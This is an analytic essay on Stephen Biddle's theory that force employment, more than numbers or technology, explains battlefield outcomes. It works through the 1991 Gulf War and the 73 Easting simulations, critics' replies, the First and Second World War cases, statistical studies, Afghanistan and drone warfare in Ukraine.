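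The Iraqi army was smaller than the Coalition had believed. The US estimated during the war that it had 547,000 troops. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned after the war, estimated 200,000 to 220,000 on the eve of the ground attack. But in several important battles the Americans had no local advantage in numbers. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked an Iraqi brigade of roughly equal size, which held a front of less than 10 km, and destroyed its armour in 40 minutes without losing a soldier.

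Biddle counts poor Iraqi skill as part of the explanation, but he doubts that it is enough on its own. British troops were much better than the Italians they fought in North Africa in 1941, and the Royal Marines were much better than the Argentine conscripts they fought in 1982, yet both lost soldiers at ten or more times the Coalition's rate. For skill alone to explain 1991, the gap between the armies would have to be far larger than in those wars. This is the least secure of his rebuttals, because nobody had measured such gaps. He also concedes that several modest causes might together explain the result, though he thinks each looks too weak for that.

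### The Battle of 73 Easting

Biddle examined in particular detail the Battle of 73 Easting, fought on 26 February and named after a north-south line on soldiers' maps because the desert had so few landmarks. Three troops of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment, each with 20 to 30 armoured vehicles, were scouting ahead of VII Corps in a sandstorm. At about 4 p.m. one troop, commanded by Captain H. R. McMaster, ran into a brigade of the Guard's Tawakalna Division. McMaster, who later wrote the critique of network-centric warfare, attacked at once with nine tanks and twelve Bradleys, which are lightly armoured fighting vehicles. In about 40 minutes his troop destroyed 37 T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles.

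The other two troops attacked as well, and the Americans later repelled an Iraqi counterattack. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles and suffered about 600 casualties. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American, and American fire destroyed another Bradley by mistake. The regiment's gunners hit with 182 of 215 shots, at ranges of up to 2,000 metres.

Biddle concentrates on three of the Iraqis' many mistakes. The most visible was how they protected their vehicles. Western armies dig a tank into the ground and hide the soil they remove, but the Republican Guard left its tanks on the surface and piled loose sand around them. American crews saw their rounds pass through both the sand and the vehicle behind it. These berms were also the only distinctive feature of a flat landscape, so they revealed the Iraqi positions from thousands of metres away.

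Iraqi artillery did little to help the rest of the force. Its gunners couldn't adjust their fire onto moving vehicles, which is difficult, or even mass it on a fixed point as the Americans drove past. When the Tawakalna counterattacked after dark, it made only a rudimentary attempt to suppress the Americans with artillery or to hide its advance with smoke.

The Iraqi covering force, the observers posted well ahead of the main position, gave no warning of the attack. A one-word radio message would have been enough. Commanders can also agree to treat a missed check-in as an alarm, in case observers are killed before they can report. The outposts at 73 Easting apparently fell without sending a message, and the local commander drew no conclusion from their silence. A captured lieutenant reported that he first knew of the attack when the turret blew off the tank next to him. In one sector, the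 Americans observed no return fire until 18 minutes after their first contact with the main Iraqi line.

### How mistakes and weapons combined

Biddle argues that better weapons make a defender's mistakes more damaging. In March 1918 British errors let the German army break through and advance 40 miles, but the Allied position survived and the Germans suffered an estimated 250,000 casualties in the offensive. Infantry with light machine guns could exploit a badly prepared defence only from within about 100 metres. By 1967 a tank could exploit one from 500 to 1,000 metres in daylight, and by 1991 from as far as 3,000 metres, at night or in a sandstorm, so the same careless positions left defenders much more exposed than in 1918.

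Air power also made Iraqi mistakes more damaging. Coalition aircraft aimed at vehicles, so the Iraqis kept fewer soldiers in them, and after weeks of bombing the crews assumed that any explosion came from the air. When American tanks opened fire, many Iraqis ran to their shelters instead of their tanks. They could have manned the tanks in time if the covering force had warned them, but it didn't, so the Americans were often shooting at empty vehicles. Biddle thinks this helps to explain how Marines with much older tanks did so well.

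Good force employment by the defenders could have prevented many of these opportunities. Enough solid earth stops any tank round, and a thermal sight can't detect a vehicle below ground level. The attackers also needed skill to avoid giving infantrymen a clear shot, because a hand-held rocket fired from the right direction can destroy the most advanced tank.

This is why Biddle calls new technology a wedge between skilled and unskilled armies. If he is right, planners who use 1991 as a guide could misjudge how large a force they need. A force that was ample against Iraq might be too small against a skilled enemy and larger than necessary against another unskilled one.

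### Refighting the battle by computer

Biddle could not observe the Battle of 73 Easting refought with better Iraqi troops, so he simulated it in Janus, a US Army combat simulation that represents individual vehicles and includes an element of chance. The starting scenario comes from *73 Easting Battle Replication* (Christenson and Zirkle, 1992) and is based on surveys of the battlefield and interviews with the soldiers. In it, 28 M1A1s, 37 Bradleys and a few support vehicles face an Iraqi brigade with 91 tanks and troop carriers. The American vehicles follow the routes they took in the real battle. The sandstorm limits ordinary sights to 400 metres, while thermal sights reach about 1,500 metres.

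Christenson and Zirkle had expected to adjust the scenario to match history, perhaps by marking some Iraqi vehicles as empty, but average losses over three runs came close to the real ones anyway. However, the simulated American tanks fired 477 rounds, while the real ones fired 125. Christenson and Zirkle attribute this difference partly to inferior data on American ammunition.

Biddle then varied the weapons, two of the three Iraqi errors (poor positions and lack of warning) and the American formation.

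| Case | US thermal sights | Coalition air supremacy | Iraqi positions | Iraqi warning | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, close to history | Yes | Yes | Poor | No | 2 |
| Both Iraqi errors corrected | Yes | Yes | Good | Yes | Almost 50 |
| Only positions corrected | Yes | Yes | Good | No | 5 |
| Only warning corrected | Yes | Yes | Poor | Yes | About 2 |
| No thermal sights, warning corrected | No | Yes | Poor | Yes | 39 |
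| No thermal sights, both errors remain | No | Yes | Poor | No | 16 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy, both errors remain | No | No | Poor | No | 40 |
| Strung-out US formation, both errors remain | Yes | Yes | Poor | No | More than 25 |

With both errors corrected, the Americans lose more than 70% of their vehicles, and Iraqi losses fall from 86 to about 30. Each Iraqi tank now waits in a pit deep enough to hide it completely, with only the commander looking out, and drives up a ramp to fire once he sees a target. The sandstorm keeps him from seeing far, so the tank stays hidden until the Americans are close, and their thermal sights have nothing to detect at long range.

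In the simulation, correcting only the Iraqi positions added three American vehicle losses, and correcting only the warning added about none. Correcting both produced almost 50 losses, compared with about five if the separate effects had simply added up. Either error alone was enough to ruin the defence, because it let the Americans use part of their advantage to the full. American skill also mattered. When Biddle spread the regiment's platoons over about 30 km, as a poorly trained unit might, losses rose more than tenfold even though the Iraqi errors and American weapons stayed the same.

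Such experiments can test whether the proposed mechanism works under stated assumptions about sights, guns and ground, but not how real soldiers would have behaved. In Janus, every crew performs to American standards unless the analyst introduces errors, so even in the base case the Iraqis shoot and maintain their vehicles far better than the real ones did. Correcting the two remaining errors then makes the defence almost faultless. Biddle says explicitly that the real Guard could not have achieved this just by digging better positions and posting better observers.

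The result also depends on tactical details. When the Army ran its own simulation with Iraqi tanks partly dug in, but without the deeper pits to hide in, American losses were much closer to those in Biddle's cases with one Iraqi error corrected. Biddle's simulated Americans also keep to their historical routes however badly the battle is going. McMaster told him that he would have used the same plan in every case, but a competent commander losing vehicles at that rate would probably have stopped and called for artillery. The figure of almost 50 is therefore more likely too high than too low.

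Technology mattered more in the variations that Christenson and Zirkle tried themselves. In clear weather, with American tactics unchanged and no air support, the two sides lost armoured vehicles at nearly equal rates. When the Iraqis had thermal sights too, the Americans lost nearly two vehicles for every Iraqi one. When the Iraqi vehicles were also turned to face the attack, they destroyed about 65 of 67 American vehicles. These Iraqi crews performed to American standards, so thermal sights made a large difference when the crews were similarly skilled and the defenders could not hide well.

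The idea of technology as a wedge needs qualifying, because Biddle's simulated defenders neutralise thermal sights through one specific method, and skilled troops may not always have such a method against a new weapon. His cases also don't directly test how much technology matters against a skilled defence. That would require a run in which a faultless Iraqi defence met Americans without thermal sights or air supremacy, and he reports none.

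### The exchange with critics in 1997

*International Security*, which had published Biddle's article, printed three critical replies in 1997, and Biddle (1997) answered them in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*. By Biddle's account, the political scientist Daryl Press argued that the Coalition had such large advantages in both skill and technology that either alone would have kept its losses low. Press cited the Burqan oil field in Kuwait, where Marines with older equipment defeated an Iraqi counterattack without loss, as evidence for skill, and Wadi al-Batin, where Iraqi tanks failed to stop M1A1s even at very close range, as evidence for technology.

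Biddle replied that Burqan was the wrong kind of battle to consider, because the Marines there were defending, or striking Iraqis who had no prepared positions. Defenders have often repelled clumsy attacks with few losses, but the Coalition was unusual in losing so few soldiers while attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 T-72s scored between four and eleven hits in total, so the battle hardly tested the M1A1 against good gunners. The Iraqis still destroyed four M1A1s by hitting their thinner side or rear armour. Skilled defenders look for such shots, and about 70% of German hits on American Sherman tanks in the Second World War struck the side or rear.

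Press and Biddle were also explaining different things. Press asked why the war was so one-sided, and he put 1967 in the same category. Biddle asked why Coalition losses were less than a tenth of Israel's in 1967, and argued that an unprecedented result needs a cause that earlier wars lacked. That argument depends on how unprecedented the result was, and judging by tank losses, the gap may have been only about fivefold. Press also reasonably argued that history alone can't easily separate the effects of better troops and better weapons when one side has both in almost every battle.

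Biddle also suspected that the Iraqis, with their poor skills, would have done no better with American equipment. On that view, the general level of technology (systemic technology) mattered more than the Coalition's lead over Iraq (dyadic technology). The simulation that gave the Iraqis thermal sights doesn't test this guess, because the simulated Iraqi crews were so good. Biddle and Press were closer on air power. In *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, Press (2001) called air power "neither sufficient nor necessary" for the victory and stressed the ground troops' training and equipment.

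Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts accused Biddle of leaving out air power, which they said had blinded the Iraqi army and pinned it down before the ground war. Biddle answered that his theory treats air power as one of the technologies that made Iraqi mistakes so costly. He also noted that the Iraqi army had still moved about five divisions into VII Corps' path after the ground attack began. He argued that bombing had not caused the army's poor skills, since the army had fought hardly any better against Iran in the 1980s, when it faced no serious air threat.

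Mahnken and Watts's own explanation was "situation awareness", an accurate picture of what is happening in a battle, together with Clausewitz's idea of friction, the accidents and surprises that build up and upset plans in war. Biddle thought both were worth studying but objected that Mahnken and Watts gave no way to tell when either had decided a battle. Their examples were Burqan and the Saudi town of Khafji, where the Coalition won even though the Iraqi attacks surprised it.

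Mahnken and Watts also said that Biddle's analysis rested almost entirely on a simulation of one battle, 73 Easting. Biddle replied that the simulation took up about eight of the article's forty pages and tested a theory he had already argued for on other grounds. Thomas Keaney, who wrote the remaining reply, thought 73 Easting unrepresentative because few other Iraqi units had massed in defence. The battle involved only about 100 of the 1,200 or more armoured vehicles in the Iraqi blocking force, but VII Corps' other battles with that force went much the same way, which supports Biddle. His evidence is weaker for the border conscripts, who barely fought. Keaney also argued that military revolutions usually come from unlike weapons meeting, as when submarines attack surface ships. Biddle answered that unlike weapons have nearly always met in battle, so their meeting can't distinguish a revolution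 from ordinary warfare.

Mahnken and Watts also criticized Biddle's scholarship, saying he had neglected important sources. He replied that they named none he had missed. They said he had underused and misquoted the Air Power Survey. He pointed to at least ten citations of it but admitted leaving out one reference. They thought he had misdescribed military assessment by ignoring the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which looked beyond counts of weapons. He answered that the office's work was a small exception, and that they themselves described most assessments as simple quantitative comparisons.

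Mahnken and Watts accused Biddle of attacking a narrow version of the revolution in military affairs (RMA) thesis and dismissing it out of hand. Biddle replied that he had addressed what they themselves called its two most plausible ideas, and that a thesis no evidence could contradict would be useless for policy. He had written in 1996 that future weapons might yet bring about a revolution, but he put the burden of proof on those who predicted radical change. Much of their evidence came from the Gulf War, so if he had explained that war correctly, they had less reason for confidence. His claim that new weapons change little between two skilled armies needed evidence from other wars, because only one side was skilled in 1991.

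## Tests of the theory in other battles and wars

In *Military Power*, Biddle tested the theory on two battles that predate the Gulf War, Operation Michael in 1918 and Operation Goodwood in 1944. He chose them as hard cases, battles in which theories based on numbers or technology predict the opposite of what happened.

### Operation Michael and Operation Goodwood

| | Operation Michael, March 1918 | Operation Goodwood, July 1944 |
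|---|---|---|
| Attacker and defender | Germany against Britain | Britain against Germany |
| Material balance | Near parity on the Western Front as a whole, with a German advantage in the attacked sector | A large British advantage in tanks, guns and aircraft |
| Attacker's tanks | Fewer than a dozen | More than 700 |
| Defence | Shallow, with few reserves | About 15 km deep, with armoured reserves |
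| Result that rival theories suggest | The attack stalls | The attack breaks through |
| Ground gained | Up to 65 km in about two weeks | About 11 km in three days |

If tanks restored movement to the Western Front, Germany should have struggled to advance in March 1918, because it had almost none. Its other weapons were much like Britain's, and its army in the west was only slightly larger than the Allied armies there. From these facts alone, an analyst would have expected progress as slow as at the Somme, where the Allies gained about 10 km in four and a half months of 1916.

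Over the winter the Germans had retrained many divisions to attack in small groups that carried light machine guns and mortars and bypassed strongpoints, leaving them for the troops behind. Their bombardment lasted about five hours, compared with a week on the Somme, so the British had little time to bring up reserves. German gunners aimed much of it at headquarters and artillery batteries, to suppress the defence while the infantry advanced.

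The British had recently copied the German defence in successive zones, but the Fifth Army, which took the heaviest blow, had not finished building its defences. It had just taken over a long stretch of front from the French and had too few troops to hold it. Too many of those troops were in isolated forward posts, with little behind them.

Numbers still explain part of the result, because the Germans had concentrated their divisions and outnumbered the British in the attacked sector by more than two to one. But the Allies had a similar local advantage on the first day of the Somme and did not break through. The fog on the morning of 21 March is a harder problem for the theory, because it hid the German infantry from British machine gunners regardless of the infantry's skill.

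A second German attack a week later, near Arras on 28 March, helps to separate these causes. The Germans used much the same methods and weapons, but they attacked in clear weather against a better-prepared defence and failed within a day. The comparison supports Biddle's emphasis on how the defenders were arranged, although the clear weather and the loss of surprise may also explain the failure.

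Operation Michael also shows a limit of force employment. Skilful tactics got the German army through the British defences, but it lacked the motor vehicles to exploit the gap. The infantry advanced on foot, outran its guns and supplies, and stopped when Allied reserves arrived by rail.

In Operation Goodwood, on 18 July 1944, three British armoured divisions attacked south from a bridgehead east of the French city of Caen after about 2,000 bombers had struck the German positions. The British had perhaps three times as many tanks as the Germans in the area and controlled the air. They should have broken through if tanks and aircraft had given attackers the advantage by 1944, or if numbers decided battles.

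The bombing wrecked the forward German positions, and the leading British tanks advanced several kilometres that morning. But the Germans had expected an attack and had arranged defended villages, gun positions and reserves one behind another, up to a ridge that overlooked the whole route. Many of the guns on the ridge survived the bombing.

British methods made those guns more dangerous. The tanks had to file over a few bridges and through narrow gaps in a minefield, and most of their artillery could not cross until they had passed. The leading division's infantry brigade had orders to clear villages near the start, so the tanks reached the ridge without enough infantry. They were also beyond the best range of their artillery. Estimates of British tank losses run from about 250 to nearly 500, depending partly on whether they include tanks later repaired.

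Advocates of dyadic technology can reasonably answer that the ground was open and that the best German tanks and anti-tank guns could destroy a British Sherman from further away than most Shermans could return fire effectively. Goodwood is therefore harder to explain by preponderance or systemic technology than by the quality of individual weapons. Historians also dispute the operation's purpose. General Bernard Montgomery, who commanded the Allied ground forces, said afterwards that he had meant mainly to hold German armour near Caen while the Americans prepared an offensive further west. If so, stopping after 11 km was less of a failure, though the losses and the planning for a deeper advance still need explaining.

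The American offensive began on 25 July, also after heavy bombing, and broke through. The German line there was thinner and had few armoured reserves behind it. Two attacks in the same month, with similar weapons, had very different results against defences of different depth. But the size of the forces differed as well as the depth, so it isn't possible to measure from these battles how much force employment contributed. Biddle also chose his cases knowing how they had ended, so larger samples are needed to learn how typical they are.

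### Statistical tests without data on force employment

Much of the statistical research on battles uses a collection that Trevor Dupuy's research organisation compiled for the US Army. Biddle and Stephen Long, another political scientist, corrected errors and removed battles that appeared twice, which left 381 battles fought since 1900. Researchers usually measure the results with the loss-exchange ratio:

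loss-exchange ratio = attacker's casualties ÷ defender's casualties

An attacker that loses 500 soldiers while inflicting 1,000 casualties has a ratio of 0.5. The ratio distinguishes between victories that would look the same in a list of winners. The United States in 1991 and the Soviet Union in its 1939-40 war against Finland both count as winners, but the Americans suffered fewer than 3 casualties for every 100 they inflicted, while the Soviets suffered more than 500.

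The data Biddle used in *Military Power* did not record whether troops had dispersed, used cover or kept reserves. He therefore tested his prediction that results would vary more widely in later decades while the average changed little. By his account, the loss-exchange ratios fitted this prediction better than they fitted the shift in the average that systemic technology theory implies.

A battle's date is a weak proxy for the interaction between weapons and skill, because much else changed over the century, including the kinds of battles in the sample. The sample covers only 18 of the 46 interstate wars of the period, and 85% of its battles involve the United States, Israel or Germany. Most of the later battles come from the Arab-Israeli wars, in which the armies differed greatly in quality, so results could vary more in later decades simply because the compilers included more uneven contests.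 The tests count against simple theories of technology and numbers, because those theories make predictions about quantities in the data, but the tests only indirectly support the claim that force employment explains the remaining variation.

Biddle's best-known statistical claim, that standard measures of national capability predict winners about as well as a coin toss, has also drawn criticism. Michael Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, points out that governments rarely fight wars they expect to lose. A weak state that fights a strong one often has some compensating advantage, such as greater resolve. The wars that occur are therefore closer contests than random pairings of states would be, so material strength will predict their outcomes badly even if it matters a great deal.

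Beckley also objects to testing the theory on casualties. A loss-exchange ratio measures how well each soldier fights, while population and total spending measure how much a state can put into the field. A large state may accept heavy losses because it can replace them, so size could win wars even though it doesn't predict casualty ratios. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compares wealth, democracy and military capability as explanations of victory in interstate wars, and finds that all three contribute but relative military capability predicts victory best. Biddle's theory doesn't try to explain the outcomes of whole wars, but this result still makes the coin-toss comparison a poor reason to disregard numbers.

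### A direct test of the modern system

Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz dealt with the missing data by coding force employment themselves. For *What Determines Military Victory?* (2012), they selected decisive battles from modern wars, judged how fully each army had used the modern system, and compared this with who won. Armies that used more of the modern system were more likely to win, as Biddle's theory predicts.

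This is better evidence than a trend over time because it measures the proposed cause. However, the choice of battles is a weakness. Researchers can identify decisive battles only after the war, and an army's performance in them may not represent how it usually fought. A long series of indecisive battles can wear an army down before the decisive one.

Recording only victory or defeat also discards much of what Biddle means by capability. In 1979 China won the fighting around Lang Son, in northern Vietnam, but the Vietnamese inflicted such heavy losses that Beijing decided an advance on Hanoi would be too costly in lives and equipment. A record of winners omits this Vietnamese achievement and does not distinguish a narrow victory from an easy one.

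Grauer and Horowitz measured relations between governments and their armies by counting recent coups, as Biddle and Long had done. *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* explains why this measure is unreliable. A country may have no coups because its officers accept civilian rule, as in the United States, or because a dictator has made his army too divided and frightened to attempt one, as in Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Counting coups gives both countries the same score, although Biddle would expect their armies to fight very differently. The problem affects explanations of why armies adopt the modern system more than the finding that armies using it tend to win.

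### Whether wealth explains skill

Beckley took the data and methods of Biddle and Long and added economic development. For each battle he calculated the attacker's share of the two sides' combined income per person:

attacker's income share = attacker's income per person ÷ (attacker's + defender's income per person)

If the attacker's income is $6,000 per person and the defender's is $2,000, the attacker's share of the two incomes combined is 0.75. The richer side tended to inflict more casualties for each one it suffered. This relationship held when Beckley dropped the battles with the most extreme income differences, when he kept only one battle a month for each pair of opponents, and when he measured development by energy use or steel production. It also appeared in a separate set of wars between two states.

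Biddle and Long had found that armies from better-educated countries did better, and that certain pairings of religious cultures were associated with better or worse results. When Beckley added income, the effect of education and most of the effects of culture were no longer statistically significant. Democracy was associated with worse performance, as Biddle and Long had also found once they controlled for other factors. A record of recent coups still predicted poor performance, even with income included.

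These results challenge some explanations of why armies become skilled, but they don't show that skill is unimportant. Beckley argues that rich countries field both better equipment and better-trained soldiers, and he cites Biddle on why soldiers need difficult tactics to survive. Training uses fuel, ammunition and spare parts, which poor states often have to save. The Soviet army reportedly used its tanks only for special exercises once or twice a year because their engines wore out quickly.

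Beckley's regressions include education and democracy but no measure of how armies fought, so they can't separate the effect of force employment from that of weapons. If wealth pays for training, and training teaches soldiers to avoid exposure, income would predict casualty ratios even if force employment were the direct cause. Income would predict them just as well if rich armies won because their guns shot further. Military spending per soldier stopped mattering once he included the other variables, which suggests that wealth does more than buy weapons, although the data don't show what else it does.

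Poor countries with skilful armies, and rich countries with clumsy ones, would help settle the matter. Beckley accepts Eliot Cohen's description of North Vietnam as an exception that proves the rule. But the collection contains only one battle from the Vietnam War, so the most prominent poor army with a reputation for skill is almost absent. Britain was richer per person than Germany in both world wars, yet the Germans broke through its lines in March 1918 and it failed to break through theirs at Goodwood. However, a relationship that holds on average can have exceptions, and neither battle was a clear German success by casualties alone.

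Wealth also changes too slowly to explain sudden changes in performance. British and German incomes did not change between 21 March 1918 and the fighting near Arras a week later. Plausibly, wealth affects which states *can* build skilled armies, while politics and doctrine affect whether they do and how those armies perform in a particular battle. Beckley's approach still has an important practical advantage for planners, because income is easy to look up before a war, unlike force employment.

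### Precision bombing and local allies in Afghanistan

In October 2001 the United States began bombing the Taliban, who governed most of Afghanistan. A few hundred American special forces and intelligence officers joined the Taliban's Afghan opponents, identified targets with lasers and satellite navigation, and directed precision bombs onto them. The northern city of Mazar-i-Sharif fell in November, and the Taliban gave up Kandahar, their last major city, in early December. Supporters of military transformation saw this "Afghan model" as a way to win with very few American ground troops.

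The campaign is a strong case for technology because so much else stayed the same. The opposition forces in the north had fought the Taliban for years without defeating them. Their skill didn't improve in October, but after American aircraft joined them they took most of the country in weeks. One review of *Military Power* lists the war among the "middle-intensity" conflicts that the theory covers, so Biddle could not dismiss it as outside the theory's scope.

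Biddle interviewed American participants and divided the campaign by how the enemy behaved. Early on, many Taliban fighters stood on open ridges or moved in visible columns, and aircraft destroyed them from far away. The survivors quickly learned to spread out, hide their vehicles and use their radios less. At Bai Beche in early November, defenders in old Soviet-built positions endured about two days of heavy bombing and were still resisting when opposition horsemen overran them. South of Kandahar in December, fighters used dry stream beds to approach American-backed troops unseen.

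The most telling evidence came from Operation Anaconda in March 2002, in which American and Afghan troops attacked al-Qaeda fighters in the Shah-i-Kot valley. The Americans first searched a small area intensively with aircraft and other sensors. According to Biddle, they still found fewer than half of the enemy positions before ground troops ran into them, even though the enemy had no air force and few means of interfering with the sensors. However, mountains with many caves and folds are unusually good places to hide.

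Biddle concluded that bombing could not replace skilled soldiers on the ground. In his view, the Afghan model succeeded where local allies had skill and motivation comparable to the enemy's, because they could then exploit the advantage air power gave them. At Tora Bora in December 2001, Afghan militias were reluctant to advance into the mountains, and Osama bin Laden escaped.

Richard Andres, Craig Wills and Thomas Griffith, who all had links to the US Air Force, disputed this in *International Security* in the winter of 2005-06. They argued that the model could work even with allies less skilled than the enemy, because the allies' main job is to make the enemy choose between gathering and dispersing. In their account, defenders must gather and occupy positions to stop even mediocre ground troops, and aircraft then destroy the defenders they can see. If the defenders disperse and hide to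 survive the bombing, they become too weak at any one place to stop the advance.

Andres and his colleagues accept much of Biddle's reasoning about exposure, since they argue that aircraft and infantry together expose an enemy who could survive either alone. They disagree with him about how good the infantry must be. Biddle thinks that a few hidden defenders with machine guns can stop unskilled troops at close range, where bombs are hard to use safely. Andres and his colleagues think that such defenders, once isolated, rarely hold for long.

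The war in Afghanistan doesn't settle whether skill or technology matters more, partly because many Taliban commanders changed sides when defeat looked likely. Their defections spared the opposition some battles that would have tested its skill. In northern Iraq in 2003, American special forces and Kurdish fighters advanced against a larger Iraqi army, but the main cities there fell only after Baghdad had, so the government's collapse may explain their fall. The 2011 war in Libya offers some evidence for both views. NATO aircraft stopped government armour outside Benghazi within days, but inexperienced rebels needed about five more months to take the capital.

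The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Biddle's original scepticism might suggest. Precision air power turned a stalemate into a rapid victory without a matching improvement in the allies' tactics, which is a large effect for technology. But the victory depended heavily on exposed opponents and on troops willing to take the ground. A government planning to repeat it would need to know whether its enemy had learned from the first few weeks of the war how to avoid exposure.

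### The 2005 roundtable on Biddle's book

In June 2005 the *Journal of Strategic Studies* published several reviews of *Military Power* and a reply from Biddle. Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, asked in his title whether the book offered a theory of battle or a theory of war. His question resembles Owens's objection that Germany fought well and still lost both world wars. Operation Michael made one of the largest advances on the Western Front since 1914, yet Germany asked for an armistice less than eight months later. A theory that explains the advance gives little guidance on whether ordering it was wise.

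Michael Horowitz and Stephen Rosen (2005), in *Evolution or Revolution*, praised Biddle's command of the technical literature and his effort to make it accessible. The question in their title also applies to the modern system itself. Between 1914 and 1918, armies abandoned their old formations, reorganised their infantry and rewrote their doctrine. If a revolution in military affairs includes new methods as well as new weapons, this was one. Biddle would then be describing a revolution and claiming that no comparable change had followed it by 2004. His evidence can support that claim, but it can't rule out a future change of the same size.

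Readers also disagree about how strong the book's thesis is. Richard Kugler, reviewing *Military Power* in 2005, read Biddle as arguing that force employment matters as much as numbers and technology. The two hard cases and Grauer and Horowitz's results fit that reading well. Biddle's stronger claim is that new weapons make little difference when both armies use the modern system. Testing this claim requires many battles between skilled armies with unequal weapons, and there have been few.

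### Whether skill is more than a label for the winner

Dupuy's combat models show how an analyst can end up inferring an army's skill from its victory. They multiply one side's fighting power by a combat effectiveness value, which represents better leadership, training and other human factors. With a value of 1.5, 1,000 soldiers count as roughly 1,500.

The Dupuy Institute tested one such model by running it on past battles, first without this value and then with one suggested by the actual result. The institute's *Validating A Combat Model (Part VI)* (2019) gives the example of Hill 142 in France, which US Marines captured from the Germans in June 1918. Without the value, the model predicted that the Germans would hold. With a value of 1.5 for the Marines, it predicted that the Marines would win. In another battle, with a value of 1.9 for a German assault group, the model predicted a draw.

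The Dupuy Institute's *Validating A Combat Model (Part IV)* (2019) reports that the model correctly identified 57% of results from the First World War on its first run, and 97% of results from modern battles on its second run, after an adjustment. The figures come from different wars, so the adjustment may not account for the whole gap. Only the first run resembles a forecast, because the second uses information about who won. In one Second World War battle, described in *Validating A Combat Model (Part V)* (2019), the model was right before the adjustment and wrong after it.

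The institute partly guarded against circular reasoning by asking whether the value favoured the side that other evidence suggested was better. The Marines, for example, had scored highly in several other battles. A stricter method would calculate their value from those battles alone and then use that value, unchanged, to predict the outcome at Hill 142.

Biddle's theory is less open to the charge that it infers force employment from the outcome where it concerns depth and reserves. The Germans had built their deep defence at Goodwood before the first British tank moved, and the British Fifth Army's lack of reserves was known in early 1918. The risk of circular reasoning is greater when judging whether troops used cover well or coordinated their fire, because historians often learn of this from accounts meant to explain a defeat. In Afghanistan, for example, it is easy to treat an ally's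 failure to advance as the evidence that it lacked skill.

Grauer and Horowitz's coding faces this risk too, because anyone who reads a history of a decisive battle learns who won. Researchers could reduce it by giving coders only maps, orders and training records from before the fighting. *Strategies and Tactics in Armed Conflict* shows that direct coding is possible on a large scale. It records the methods that governments and their foreign supporters used in 197 internal conflicts between 1945 and 2013. Most of these were wars against insurgents, however, and testing Biddle's theory would require the same coding for battles between armies.

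## Drones and constant surveillance in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have fought since February 2022 under closer observation than any armies before them, first by satellites and later by millions of cheap drones. Their war is the best test so far of whether sensors and weapons can defeat the modern system by making hiding useless. In 2023 Biddle argued that sensors and weapons hadn't come close to doing this. Drones have since become the leading cause of combat deaths on both sides, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 could support a different answer.

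### Biddle's argument in 2023

Biddle argued in "Back in the Trenches", an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that the equipment in Ukraine was often new but the results looked much like those of the world wars. He was answering people such as the military strategist T. X. Hammes and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who thought drones were transforming war. He gave a shorter version of the argument in *Military Times* in August 2023.

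He began with tanks, of which Russia had about 3,400 in service at the invasion and Ukraine about 900. The Ukrainian figure and the low Russian figure below come from Oryx, a group that counts losses from photographs. The high Russian figure comes from Ukraine's Defence Ministry.

| Army and period | Tanks lost, as a share of those it started with |
|---|---|
| Britain, four days at Amiens, August 1918 | 98% |
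| Germany, 1943 | 113% |
| Germany, 1944 | 122% |
| Soviet Union, 1943 | 109% |
| Soviet Union, 1944 | 80% |
| Russia, first 350 days of the invasion | 50% to 96% |
| Ukraine, first 350 days of the invasion | At least 51% |

The annual loss rate for tanks could exceed 100% because factories kept sending new ones. Few people called the tank obsolete in 1918 or 1943, so Biddle saw no reason to do so in 2023.

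The Amiens figure is the weakest of these. Critics have objected that most of the British tanks there broke down, got stuck or wore out, and that German fire disabled only a minority. If so, the figure reflects the unreliability of 1918 engines more than the effectiveness of anti-tank weapons. Biddle could answer that a commander has lost a tank that no longer works, whatever the cause, and his comparison with the Second World War doesn't depend on Amiens. But the 2022 count relies on photographs of wrecks, which miss most tanks that break down behind the lines, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the 1918 count. Loss rates also can't show whether tanks are still useful, because an army that stops sending them forward will lose very few.

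Biddle's artillery comparison takes more steps. He assumed that artillery caused 85% of Russian casualties. He then combined the Ukrainian ministry's count of 146,820 Russian losses in the first year with a Brookings estimate that Ukraine had fired 1.65 million rounds:

0.85 × 146,820 ÷ 16,500 ≈ 7.6 casualties per hundred rounds

He rounded this to eight casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. He read the series as steady growth of about 0.05 a year, with no sudden jump when drones began to find targets for the guns. Much of the argument depends on whether the ministry was counting casualties or deaths. *Military Times* gives the ministry's figure as casualties, but the copy of the full essay that Vandenbroeck reprints in *The Ukraine Trenches* gives it as deaths. If it meant deaths, and two soldiers were wounded for each one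 killed, the casualty rate would be about 23 per hundred rounds, well above the trend. "Casualties" is probably the right reading.

Biddle also argued that armies could still take ground despite new weapons. By his figures, Russia seized about 109,000 square km in the first month of the invasion. Ukraine then retook about 49,000 around Kyiv, 6,000 near Kharkiv and 1,200 near Kherson. Other attacks stalled, as at Bakhmut, where Russia fought for ten months and suffered perhaps 60,000 to 100,000 casualties. He found the same mix of large gains and stalled attacks in the world wars. Germany took some 10,000 square km in the spring of 1918 with almost no tanks, but failed to break through at Kursk in 1943 despite having a great many. The Ukrainian gains around Kyiv are a doubtful example, because the Russians there withdrew after their own advance had failed. All of the large gains in Ukraine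 also date from 2022, before either army had many small attack drones.

Biddle attributed these ordinary results to dispersion and cover. He estimated that one volley from an artillery battalion could wipe out 100 soldiers packed along a 200-yard front. If the same soldiers spread out over an area 1,000 yards wide and 200 yards deep, they might lose fewer than ten, and with some concealment perhaps five. Dispersion also made soldiers too costly to target with precise weapons. A guided shell costs about $100,000, which is too much to spend on two soldiers in a foxhole even when a drone has found them. This last argument depended on the price of precise weapons, which would soon fall sharply.

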